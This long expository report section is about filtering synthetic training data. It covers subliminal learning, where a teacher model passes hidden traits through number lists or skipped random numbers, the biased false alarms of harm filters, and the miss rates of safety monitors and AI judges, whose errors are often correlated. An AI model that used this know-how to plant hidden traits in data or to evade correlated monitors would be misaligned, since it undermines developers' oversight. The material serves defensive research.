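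Some filters select data by its effect on the model instead of its content. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using EK-FAC, the same influence estimate that failed to beat an LLM judge on the financial advice. They scored whole number lists and single tokens in three models, with three animal preferences for each. Scoring tokens worked better than scoring lists. For a Qwen model and a preference for dogs, training on only the most influential 10% of tokens had the same effect as training on all of them, so the signal was concentrated enough to remove. The separation was much weaker for elephants, and in OLMo 3, scores for whole lists were nearly useless for every animal except dogs. The researchers found no consistent explanation for these differences.

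Masking divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers, usually worked better than any influence estimate. To find these tokens, a developer needs several alternative teachers that differ only in the trait. EK-FAC needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, so both methods require the developer to know roughly what to look for.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, remove that requirement. They have one teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. A trait should change every copy similarly, while useful skills should change them by different amounts. The method therefore favours directions in which the average change is large compared with the variance across copies.

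Suppose four datasets move the model by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along a trait's direction, and by 2, 2, 8 and 8 along a skill's direction. The skill has a larger average than the trait (5 against 1), but also a larger variance (9 against 0.01). Dividing the average by the variance gives 0.56 for the skill and 100 for the trait.

In the experiments, removing this direction suppressed animal preferences with little or no loss of task performance. Exaggerating it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could use this to identify an unknown trait. The evidence comes from one model, one kind of training and simple preferences that the teacher held in every task. The method also returns a direction even when there is no trait to find. It works on the trained models' parameters and leaves the dataset unchanged, so it isn't strictly a data filter. *Subliminal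 Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) likewise identifies acquired traits from a student's parameter changes without using the training data.

### The dispute over low-rank training

Like Rosser and Lee, Vo and colleagues used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. LoRA's rank is the number of independent directions in which training can change each weight matrix. If subliminal learning needs a low rank, it may matter little to developers who train all the parameters.

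Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile artifact of LoRA's settings. With 10,000 examples, they found that transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank, which differed between animals, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training, but they treat this as a clue to how it works, not as a reason to dismiss it.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how large each training step is. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned it for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student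 named the cat 87% of the time at rank 1, but 3% of the time after full fine-tuning.

With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new examples. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model with many free parameters can memorise a small dataset, but that learning the teacher's general tendency is simpler when the dataset is large. Penalties that keep a model close to its starting point also strengthened transfer, although developers might expect them to limit side effects. The reported rates are on the high side because the researchers used the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each case.

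Tang and colleagues independently observed transfer under full fine-tuning in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Transfer therefore doesn't require low-rank training, though low-rank training greatly reduces the data needed. Commercial fine-tuning sets can contain millions of examples, more than any of these experiments used for full fine-tuning, so a null result with 10,000 examples is weak evidence that transfer won't occur at that scale.

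### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues' account would explain this, since different models represent the same concept differently. In their tests, steering vectors from OLMo did not help OLMo predict numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

More sensitive tests have since found weak transfer. Tang and colleagues compared many pairs of small models and counted how often a student showed a stronger preference than every control student. The table also gives the typical rise in preference among those students.

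| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Subliminal learning therefore does not require models to share a starting point, but sharing one makes a large difference. This slightly weakens the case against subliminal learning as the source of Gemini's inherited traits, which passed between models with different initial parameters. Typical effects of one or two points would still be too small to explain those traits.

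Stronger transfer between model families has occurred with ordinary text. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model that favours, for example, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions, and a judge removes every answer that seems to hint at the preference. Feng and colleagues report that the remaining answers still contain subtle traces of it, which people and judge models can often identify by reading. Better content filters might help in this case, because part of what carries over is visible in the text.

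### Checking the teacher and recording the data's origin

When a teacher model that loves owls generates lists of numbers, no single list expresses that preference. A filter therefore has no examples of the trait to catch or miss, and its miss rate is undefined (0/0). A dataset from this teacher and one from a neutral teacher would both contain no harmful examples before or after filtering, yet students trained on them would behave differently. Cutting a filter's miss rate from 5% to 0.1% reduces visible carry-over but doesn't reduce this difference.

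Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the model that writes the data and tracking where the data came from. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* supports testing the teacher. It separated the model that wrote the answers from the teacher, the model the student learned to match. A misaligned teacher could pass on misalignment even when an aligned model had written the answers, and an aligned teacher could correct a misaligned student even on misaligned data.

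A teacher check can fail in several ways. The results with empty system prompts suggest that a developer should test the teacher under many prompts, including the one it will use when writing data. The developer also has to think of a trait before testing for it. A teacher's score is also an imperfect guide to what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach models to prefer bears, and writing the documents in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but reduced the transfer to students. For more evidence, the developer could run a small trial that trains one student on the teacher's data and another on data from a trusted model, then compare the two, much as the researchers did in these experiments.

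Provenance, a record of the data's origin, gives developers information they cannot get by reading the text. They can see which datasets come from a teacher with the same base model as the student, the case where transfer is strongest. They can also see which datasets share a teacher, which Egan and colleagues' method requires. If a teacher later turns out to have a harmful trait, they can find and remove everything it wrote, including text that looks harmless. The record has to go back further than the immediate teacher, because in Vo and colleagues' lineages the tenth generation learned from a model that was nine steps removed from any text about owls.

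A provenance record may be incomplete even if it lists every teacher model. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment that used no teacher. Long and Paulo generated lists of uniformly random numbers and calculated which numbers would push a model away from naming a particular animal, such as the elephant. Training on the same lists while skipping those numbers changed the model's stated favourite animal. A record that listed only the random number generator would be accurate but wouldn't explain this change, so it would also need to include the rule for which numbers to skip.

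## Harmless text that filters delete

False alarms can build up over generations just as misses can. A model learns nothing from the examples a filter deleted, so it writes less of that kind of text for the next model. If the filter wrongly deletes the same share of every kind of harmless text, the next model just has less data, but if it deletes a larger share of the text by or about one group of people, that group's share of the data shrinks.

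### Missing women in DALL·E 2's training images

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2022 with DALL·E 2, its text-to-image model. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of a dataset of hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI set its classifiers to catch nearly all harmful images, even though this caused many false alarms, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

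To measure the effect, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content. But when asked for "a ceo", it drew almost only men, while the unfiltered model drew a smaller majority of men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

OpenAI suggests two causes. The original dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased. Only the second involves false alarms, because with the first, a filter that classified every image correctly could still change the balance of people shown.

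The company corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting every remaining dog twice restores the balance. To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and set:

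weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, "woman" was only 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data, and "man" was 1% more frequent.

### The C4 word list

C4 is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that developers have used to train several language models. Its creators deleted every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, which was originally made to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this filter and found that it removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

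The researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations, including some about same-sex marriage, were especially likely to be deleted.

Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page. The list deleted 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Some of the deleted pages were harmful, so these percentages are not false-alarm rates. The dialect model was also trained on tweets and may misjudge longer web pages.

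Taken at face value, the figures mean that one pass of the filter reduced the ratio of African American English to White-aligned English to 62% of its former value. But African American English was already scarce before filtering. It made up 0.07% of the finished corpus, which implies that it made up only about 0.11% before the word list was applied.

### Newer filters, and how little they agree

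In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested seven filters on five samples of web pages from August 2024. Each sample had about 103,000 documents and 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin the researchers could look up. "Post-colonial" is the study's term for people with origins in formerly colonised countries, including minorities in the West such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed.

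| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
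| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

All five harm filters removed mentions of women at the highest rate, though the difference was tiny for Perspective API. Some of these removals were probably intended, since the occupation most often removed for Western women was pornographic actor.

The last two rows are quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted collection. They removed far more text than the harm filters and had the opposite effect on gender. The OpenWebText filter raised the ratio of mentions of Western women to mentions of Western men by about 21%, more than enough to offset the effect of any one harm filter. An audit of the harm filter alone could therefore give the wrong idea of who is missing from the final dataset. But quality filters can't replace harm filters, since the OpenWebText filter kept 69% of the sentences that the harm filters had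 flagged.

The classifiers also disagreed about what to remove. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and Profanity-check flagged 2,155, but Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences FastText flagged. Switching classifiers can therefore change which subjects a model never sees, even if the amount of deleted text stays about the same.

Another audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined four pretraining filters and three guardrail models, which screen text while a system is in use. It covered about 103,000 web documents. The next table gives results for sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged.

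| Percentage flagged | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Hatebase slur list | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.5 | 25.5 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 |

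These percentages are weak evidence of how often the filters flag ordinary text about each group. The C4 word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people that at least one filter had flagged, not 76.8% of all such sentences. The guardrail results are better evidence because the guardrails had no part in selecting the sentences. All three guardrails flagged sentences about women more often than those about men, and sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people.

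The filters differed most on sentences that mentioned Central America. The word list flagged 99.3% of them and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%, but the Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1%. Rates this extreme may come from a narrow set of similar pages.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. By their judgment, the filters' precision was about 12%, but the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so precision on ordinary web text may differ. The Dolma classifier flagged one sentence that explained how doctors examine warts.

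The students did not always agree with each other either, giving the same verdict on 85% of sentences. In their written reasons, they argued for removing some advertisements for sex work because the text objectified women, and for keeping others because removal would make sex workers less visible. A false-alarm rate depends on who judges what is harmless, so a different panel could produce a different rate for text like this.

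### How unequal false alarms compound

Suppose a filter wrongly deletes 2% of the harmless text about a large group and 8% of the harmless text about a small one. If each model exactly reproduces the mix of text it was trained on, the small group's size relative to the large one after k generations, as a share of its starting value, is:

((1 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.02))ᵏ = 0.939ᵏ

It falls to 73% after five generations and 53% after ten. Fresh human text slows the decline. The next table assumes that the human text has the original balance and goes through the same filter as the model-written text.

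| Fresh human text in each generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 53% | 0% |
| 10% | 78% | 68% | 61% |
| 50% | 89% | 88% | 88% |

Most of the gaps that Stranisci and Hardmeier measured are smaller than the one in this example. With the C4 word list's removal rates for Western women and Western men, the same formula gives 82% after ten generations. With FastText's rates, it gives 94%.

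The calculation also assumes that the filter makes its mistakes at random within each group, but a word list makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the filter deletes 80% of the harmless text on one subject and nothing else, and that the subject makes up 10% of the small group's text and 2.5% of the large group's. The false-alarm rates start at 8% and 2%, as before. But each new model writes less about the subject, so the filter finds less to delete. After ten generations, the small group's relative size is still 92% of its starting value. The subject has almost disappeared, with only about one in 3,000 of its texts left after five generations.

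A developer who tracks only how often a group appears could easily miss such a loss. The filter might even seem to improve, because its false-alarm rate can fall when the models stop writing the harmless text it used to delete.

### When bias grows without a filter

The calculation leaves out any bias that the models themselves can add. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, less common perspectives tend to be lost in synthetic text. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) studies how bias grows when models are trained on earlier models' outputs. A small group's share of the training data could therefore shrink faster than its false-alarm rate alone would predict.

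Bias does not always grow much, though. Taori and Hashimoto's limit on its growth depends on the model's initial error and the supply of human data, and they tested both factors with image models. In one dataset, half of the pictures showed dogs. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels over repeated retraining, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. When it supplied 50%, the share rose by 0.3 points.

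The same method made large errors on photographs of activities such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as female. After 16 rounds, that figure was 97% when models supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when they supplied 50%. A large share of new human labels hardly helped, because the first model's error was so large. In activities where most people were men, the share of people labelled male rose.

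Toxicity fell in Taori and Hashimoto's text experiment, although they describe it as amplifying. About 23% of the human-written text was toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's output. After 13 rounds, the rate was still 14.5% for models that sampled their words and had fallen to 11.5% for models that searched for the most likely text. But as toxicity fell in the search models, another fault, repetitive quotation marks, increased from 2.5 to 5.7 per text.

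The gender gap that Proskurina and colleagues measured did not compound steadily when they restarted from a clean model each time. With biographies that continued a real opening, the gap jumped from 13.2 to 17.5 in the first round, then varied between 14.2 and 18.3. A single jump like this is harmful even if the bias doesn't grow every generation.

Standard measures of quality may not reveal such changes. When training continued from the previous model, the gap grew over five rounds while the model became better at predicting its training text. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 32% over those rounds. Its score on one stereotype test ended slightly below where it started, so the measures of bias did not all move in the same direction.

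None of these loops included a harm filter. They show that a model's own bias can stay small if the model samples its output, starts with little error and receives enough fresh human data. A filter that wrongly flags one group's text more often than another's would still remove more of that group's text in every round.

### When deleting harmful text backfires

Some researchers argue that even correct deletions can do damage. A model that has seen little abuse may be bad at recognising it, and developers may then find it harder to suppress abuse in the model's output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by training OLMo models with 1 billion parameters on C4 plus text from 4chan, an online forum with much abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training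 two models at each level.

They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while the model writes. The table gives average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts.

| Method | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
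| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained only on C4 before correction, but less toxic with each correction tested. With steering, the benefit was greatest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and it shrank at higher proportions. Strong steering also reduced the success rate of automated attacks designed to draw out harmful answers, to 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the C4-only model.

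Li and colleagues attribute this to cleaner internal representations. If a concept is rare in the training data, a model may store it in a direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing that concept also damages the others. In a very small model trained on artificial sequences, this overlap shrank as the rare sequences became more common. In the OLMo models, probes detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately when the models were trained with 25% 4chan text.

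The advantage is smaller after accounting for damage to the model. Strong steering raised the loss on ordinary text to 3.23 for the 4chan model but only to 2.88 for the C4 model. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a similar loss of 2.85. It was then still much less toxic than the strongly steered C4 model on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

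In a retraining loop, the benefit would depend on steering the model whenever it writes training data. Without steering, a 4chan model would pass on more toxic text than a model trained on C4 alone. If developers released its weights, other people could also run it without steering.

Removing toxic text from training data could make the resulting model a worse filter. The OLMo models became steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan data in their training rose, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing toxic pretraining text made models worse at identifying it. If a developer uses each new model to filter the next dataset, the miss rate might therefore rise over generations. Filtering with a separate model that was trained on harmful text would avoid this.

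The case for keeping toxic text does not extend easily to dangerous knowledge. Abuse mostly uses common words, and the model trained only on C4 could still write it. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous depend on specific facts, and O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtering can keep a model from learning such facts. To refuse a request for these instructions, a model needs to recognise the request but doesn't need to know the answer. Li and colleagues studied only toxicity and leave open whether their result holds for other kinds of unwanted data.

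### Ways to lose less harmless text

OpenAI's reweighting works well when a filter has removed part of a group's text and the rest is representative, but it cannot restore a subject that the filter has removed completely. If the surviving pages about transgender people are mostly celebrity news, giving them more weight produces more celebrity news.

Reweighting can also increase the effect of misses. A harmful image that slipped through the filter may closely resemble the deleted ones and so receive a high weight. A weight of 4 gives it four times its normal influence on training. OpenAI deliberately used a fairly weak classifier to calculate the weights, so that it would pick up broad categories and not reproduce the filter's decisions. This probably limits the problem without removing it.

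According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images for its next image generator and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. In early trials, however, the people in the model's images tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI then changed how ChatGPT rewrites users' requests so that the rewritten versions specify more varied people. For text, filtering single tokens can similarly keep the harmless parts of a page.

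Developers can also label suspect text instead of deleting it. Two methods that Li and colleagues tested attach a toxicity score or a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" to each training text. The model then receives the non-toxic label as a prompt when it generates text. On ToxiGen, this reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 with scores and to 19.0 with sentences. The reductions on RealToxicityPrompts were smaller, from 31.2 to 28.3 with scores and to 30.1 with sentences.

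If a developer labels toxic text instead of deleting it, a false alarm does much less harm, because the model still learns from the text. A miss remains a problem, because the model learns that harmful text belongs under the non-toxic label. A developer who repeatedly trains models on model-generated data would also have to label each new dataset, and the harmless texts that the classifier always labels as toxic would still be rare in the output. If the model writes only under the non-toxic label, labelling could exclude much the same text as deletion.

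Rewriting a flagged text removes the harmful part but keeps the subject. *GR-SAP* replaced hazardous answers with refusals, which would be wrong for harmless answers flagged by mistake. A model asked to clean up a page in African American English might turn it into standard English, keeping the information but losing the dialect. The rewritten text could also carry traits of the rewriting model.

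Fresh human data is the most direct way to replace what filters delete, but only if it includes the kinds of text they removed. African American English made up only about 0.11% of pages before the word list was applied, so it would remain rare in another general web crawl, and the same filter would again remove much of it. A developer would have to collect such text deliberately and check by hand what the filter flags. Human examples cost far more than synthetic ones, but relatively few are needed for a small group.

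Developers need false-alarm rates for each group to know where to spend that money. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing how often a filter flags text about different groups and consulting those groups about how training data represents them. Few developers publish enough for anyone else to make these measurements. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent reports mostly describe harm filters in general terms, without providing the code or the filtered data.

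## How accurate today's harm filters are and how misses are measured

Most published error rates for harm filters come from tests of products that anyone can download or buy. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection compared its own filter, Iris Content Guard, with seven other open models. The part of the comparison most relevant to training data used 1,040 harmful and 3,298 harmless answers from AI assistants, including answers to borderline requests.

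### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

At their default settings, the models flagged between 1.7% and 12.8% of the harmless answers, so their detection rates were not comparable. Ovalle and colleagues therefore compared them at the same 5% false-alarm limit used for requests. Iris caught 93.2% of the harmful answers, followed by the stricter of two settings of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard at 66.3% and Mistral's Shieldstral at 65.7%.

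The table compares these results with F1. The default detection rates follow from the published F1 scores and false alarms.

| | F1 | Harmless flagged, default | Harmful caught, default | Harmful caught, 5% limit | Harmful caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 89.0% | 5.8% | 95% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 81.3% | 11.0% | 92% | 48.3% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.3% | 12.8% | 94% | 31.0% | 78.6% |
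| Qwen3Guard, strict | 73.9% | 6.4% | 71% | 66.3% | 78.1% |
| Shieldstral | 71.0% | 4.5% | 63% | 65.7% | 76.3% |

GLM and DeepSeek are one point apart on F1 but 17 points apart in the share of harmful answers they catch at the 5% limit. Shieldstral's F1 is nine points below DeepSeek's, yet it catches more than twice as many harmful answers at that limit. By default, GLM and DeepSeek catch almost as many harmful answers as Iris, but they flag about twice as many harmless ones. The ranking also depends on the limit, with GLM moving up to second place at 10%.

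About 24% of the test answers were harmful, far more than a developer would expect from a teacher with safety training. The next table applies the 5% results to the earlier example of 10 million answers, of which 0.5% are harmful.

| | Iris Content Guard | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers deleted | 46,600 | 32,850 |
| Harmless answers deleted | 497,500 | 497,500 |
| Precision | 8.6% | 6.2% |
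| Harmful answers kept | 3,400 | 17,150 |
| Residue | 0.036% | 0.18% |

Even with the best model in the test, fewer than one in ten deleted answers would be harmful. The two filters have similar precision, but Shieldstral leaves five times as much harmful text in the data.

### Tests by developers and by outsiders

Reflection built the winning filter, wrote the safety policy and designed the test. Other developers also report favourable results for their own products. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a filter that outperforms models up to seven times its size. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) ranks its two filters first among open filters at detecting harmful prompts. It reports a miss rate of 9.5% and a false-alarm rate of 4.3% for the smaller one.

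Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells filters, tested 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. On 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless answers, the strict setting of Qwen3Guard caught 95.8% of the harmful ones with no false alarms. The general-purpose model GPT-5.2 caught 95.4%, also with no false alarms, but took much longer per answer.

The same filter therefore missed about 4% of harmful answers in one test and 34% in the other, probably mainly because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, while Reflection included them. A developer who expects subtle harm should plan for the higher miss rate.

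A single accuracy figure can also hide whether a model mostly raises false alarms or misses harm. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave several models the same roughly 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven older benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Dedicated filters raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but several missed more harm of kinds their documentation doesn't cover.

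### Why misses are hard to count

False alarms are easy to find because they are all among the deleted answers. In the Iris example, 1,000 deletions chosen at random would include about 914 false alarms. The misses are among the 9.5 million answers that the filter accepted, and only about one in 2,800 of those is harmful. A reader who checked 1,000 accepted answers at random would find no harmful ones about 70% of the time.

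A benchmark avoids this problem by collecting harmful examples in advance, but its miss rate applies to a developer's data only if the teacher's harmful answers resemble the collected ones. The alternative is to label a random sample of the real data. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the number of labels this takes:

labels needed = recall × (1 − recall) / (w² × h)

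Here w is the standard error the developer will accept, and h is the harmful share of the data. If recall is 95%, the accepted standard error is one percentage point and the harmful share is 0.5%, the developer needs 95,000 labels. Measuring an overall accuracy of 95% with the same precision takes only 475 labels.

A developer may only need to show that the residue is below some limit r. If the residue were exactly r, the chance of finding no harm in n randomly chosen accepted examples would be (1 − r)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5%:

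n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

Kaur (2026) applies this long-established rule to safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Ruling out a 1% rate of harmful cases with 95% confidence takes 299 examples with no harmful case among them. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, and ruling out one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. At the $1.30 per human-labelled example that Banerjee and colleagues assumed, labelling 300,000 examples would cost about $390,000. The rule also applies to false alarms. Qwen3Guard raised none on 300 harmless answers, which rules out only false-alarm rates above about 1%.

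A filter that meets the limit can still fail the check. If the true residue is a third of the limit, a sample of 3/r examples will contain one harmful example on average, and none only 37% of the time. A developer who wants the check to allow one harmful example needs a sample of about 4.7/r, or 470,000 examples in this case.

The calculation also assumes that the examples are roughly independent and that readers recognise harm. Answers that a teacher wrote from a few templates provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. If readers notice only 80% of harmful answers, the required number of examples rises from 300,000 to 375,000.

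### Ways to check fewer examples

Misses are often most common just below the threshold, among examples that the filter nearly deleted. Suppose the 500,000 accepted answers closest to the threshold contain 80% of the 3,400 misses in the Iris example. A random sample of 5,000 answers from that group would contain about 27 harmful ones, compared with about two in a sample of the same size from the whole accepted set.

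But this does not prove that the total is low. The other 9 million answers would contain 680 misses, and checking 5,000 of them would probably reveal none. By the rule above, finding none would rule out only miss rates above 0.06%, so those 9 million answers could still contain up to about 5,400 misses. A developer who checks only near the threshold has to assume that the filter never gives a harmful answer a very low score.

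A safer method is to sample high-scoring examples more often but give every example some chance of selection, then weight each violation found by the inverse of that chance. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) at Pinterest found in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that this increased the share of violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11. In their simulation, moderately favoring high scores narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but the strongest preference they tried made it almost three times as wide as the moderate one did. With such a strong preference, one harmful example with a low score counts for thousands, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes it.

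A simpler version is to sample equally from each band of scores. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), this reduced the spread of recall estimates for a text classifier from 0.034 to 0.014. Marchant and Rubinstein instead update the sampling plan after each batch of labels, so the developer does not need to know in advance where the misses are.

Another option is to run a second filter and have people check what it flags among the accepted examples. Every confirmed find is a miss, so this gives a minimum. To estimate the total, a developer can borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals:

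total harmful = (caught by first × caught by second) / caught by both

The formula assumes that the filters make their mistakes independently. Suppose there are 50,000 harmful answers, of which each filter misses 10% and 5% are missed by both. Each filter catches 45,000 answers, including 42,500 that the other also catches. The formula then estimates a total of about 47,650 harmful answers, which implies that only about 150 escaped both filters, when 2,500 did.

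An AI judge can also replace the human reader, but harm is so rare among the accepted examples that most of its flags may be false alarms. Dobi and colleagues give a correction for known error rates:

true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If one in 100,000 examples left after filtering is harmful, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 100 harmless examples for every harmful one. Even a tiny error in its estimated false-alarm rate would make the result unreliable. People could recheck the roughly 300 flags in a sample of 300,000 with little effort, but they would not see the harmful examples that the judge had missed.

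### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several AI judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers and measured how strongly their errors correlated. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, they calculate the equivalent number of independent judges as:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

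Ten judges built from five open models had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On a safety dataset, their average accuracy was 71%, and a majority vote among them was right 68% of the time.

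Choosing judges from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In the newer study, however, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company. Combining strong and weak judges worked better because they shared fewer errors. Using judges with different designs may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of AI judge made mistakes on the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other gained little.

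For two filters with the same miss rate m, a correlation of ρ between their misses gives:

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

The table uses m = 10% and the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured, although harm filters' misses may correlate more or less strongly.

| Correlation | Missed by both | First filter's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
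| 0.21 | 2.9% | 71% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 40% |

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested 21 pairs of safety monitors. In 15 of them, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than expected by chance, and combining monitors barely helped at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### Judges that favour related models

A judge may also be biased towards text from models like itself. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the image-and-text models it tested favoured their own output, and that models built on Qwen mostly favoured one another's. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a related bias towards student models trained on data the judge wrote. If this bias extends to judgements of harm, a developer who uses one model family as both teacher and filter would let more harmful answers through.

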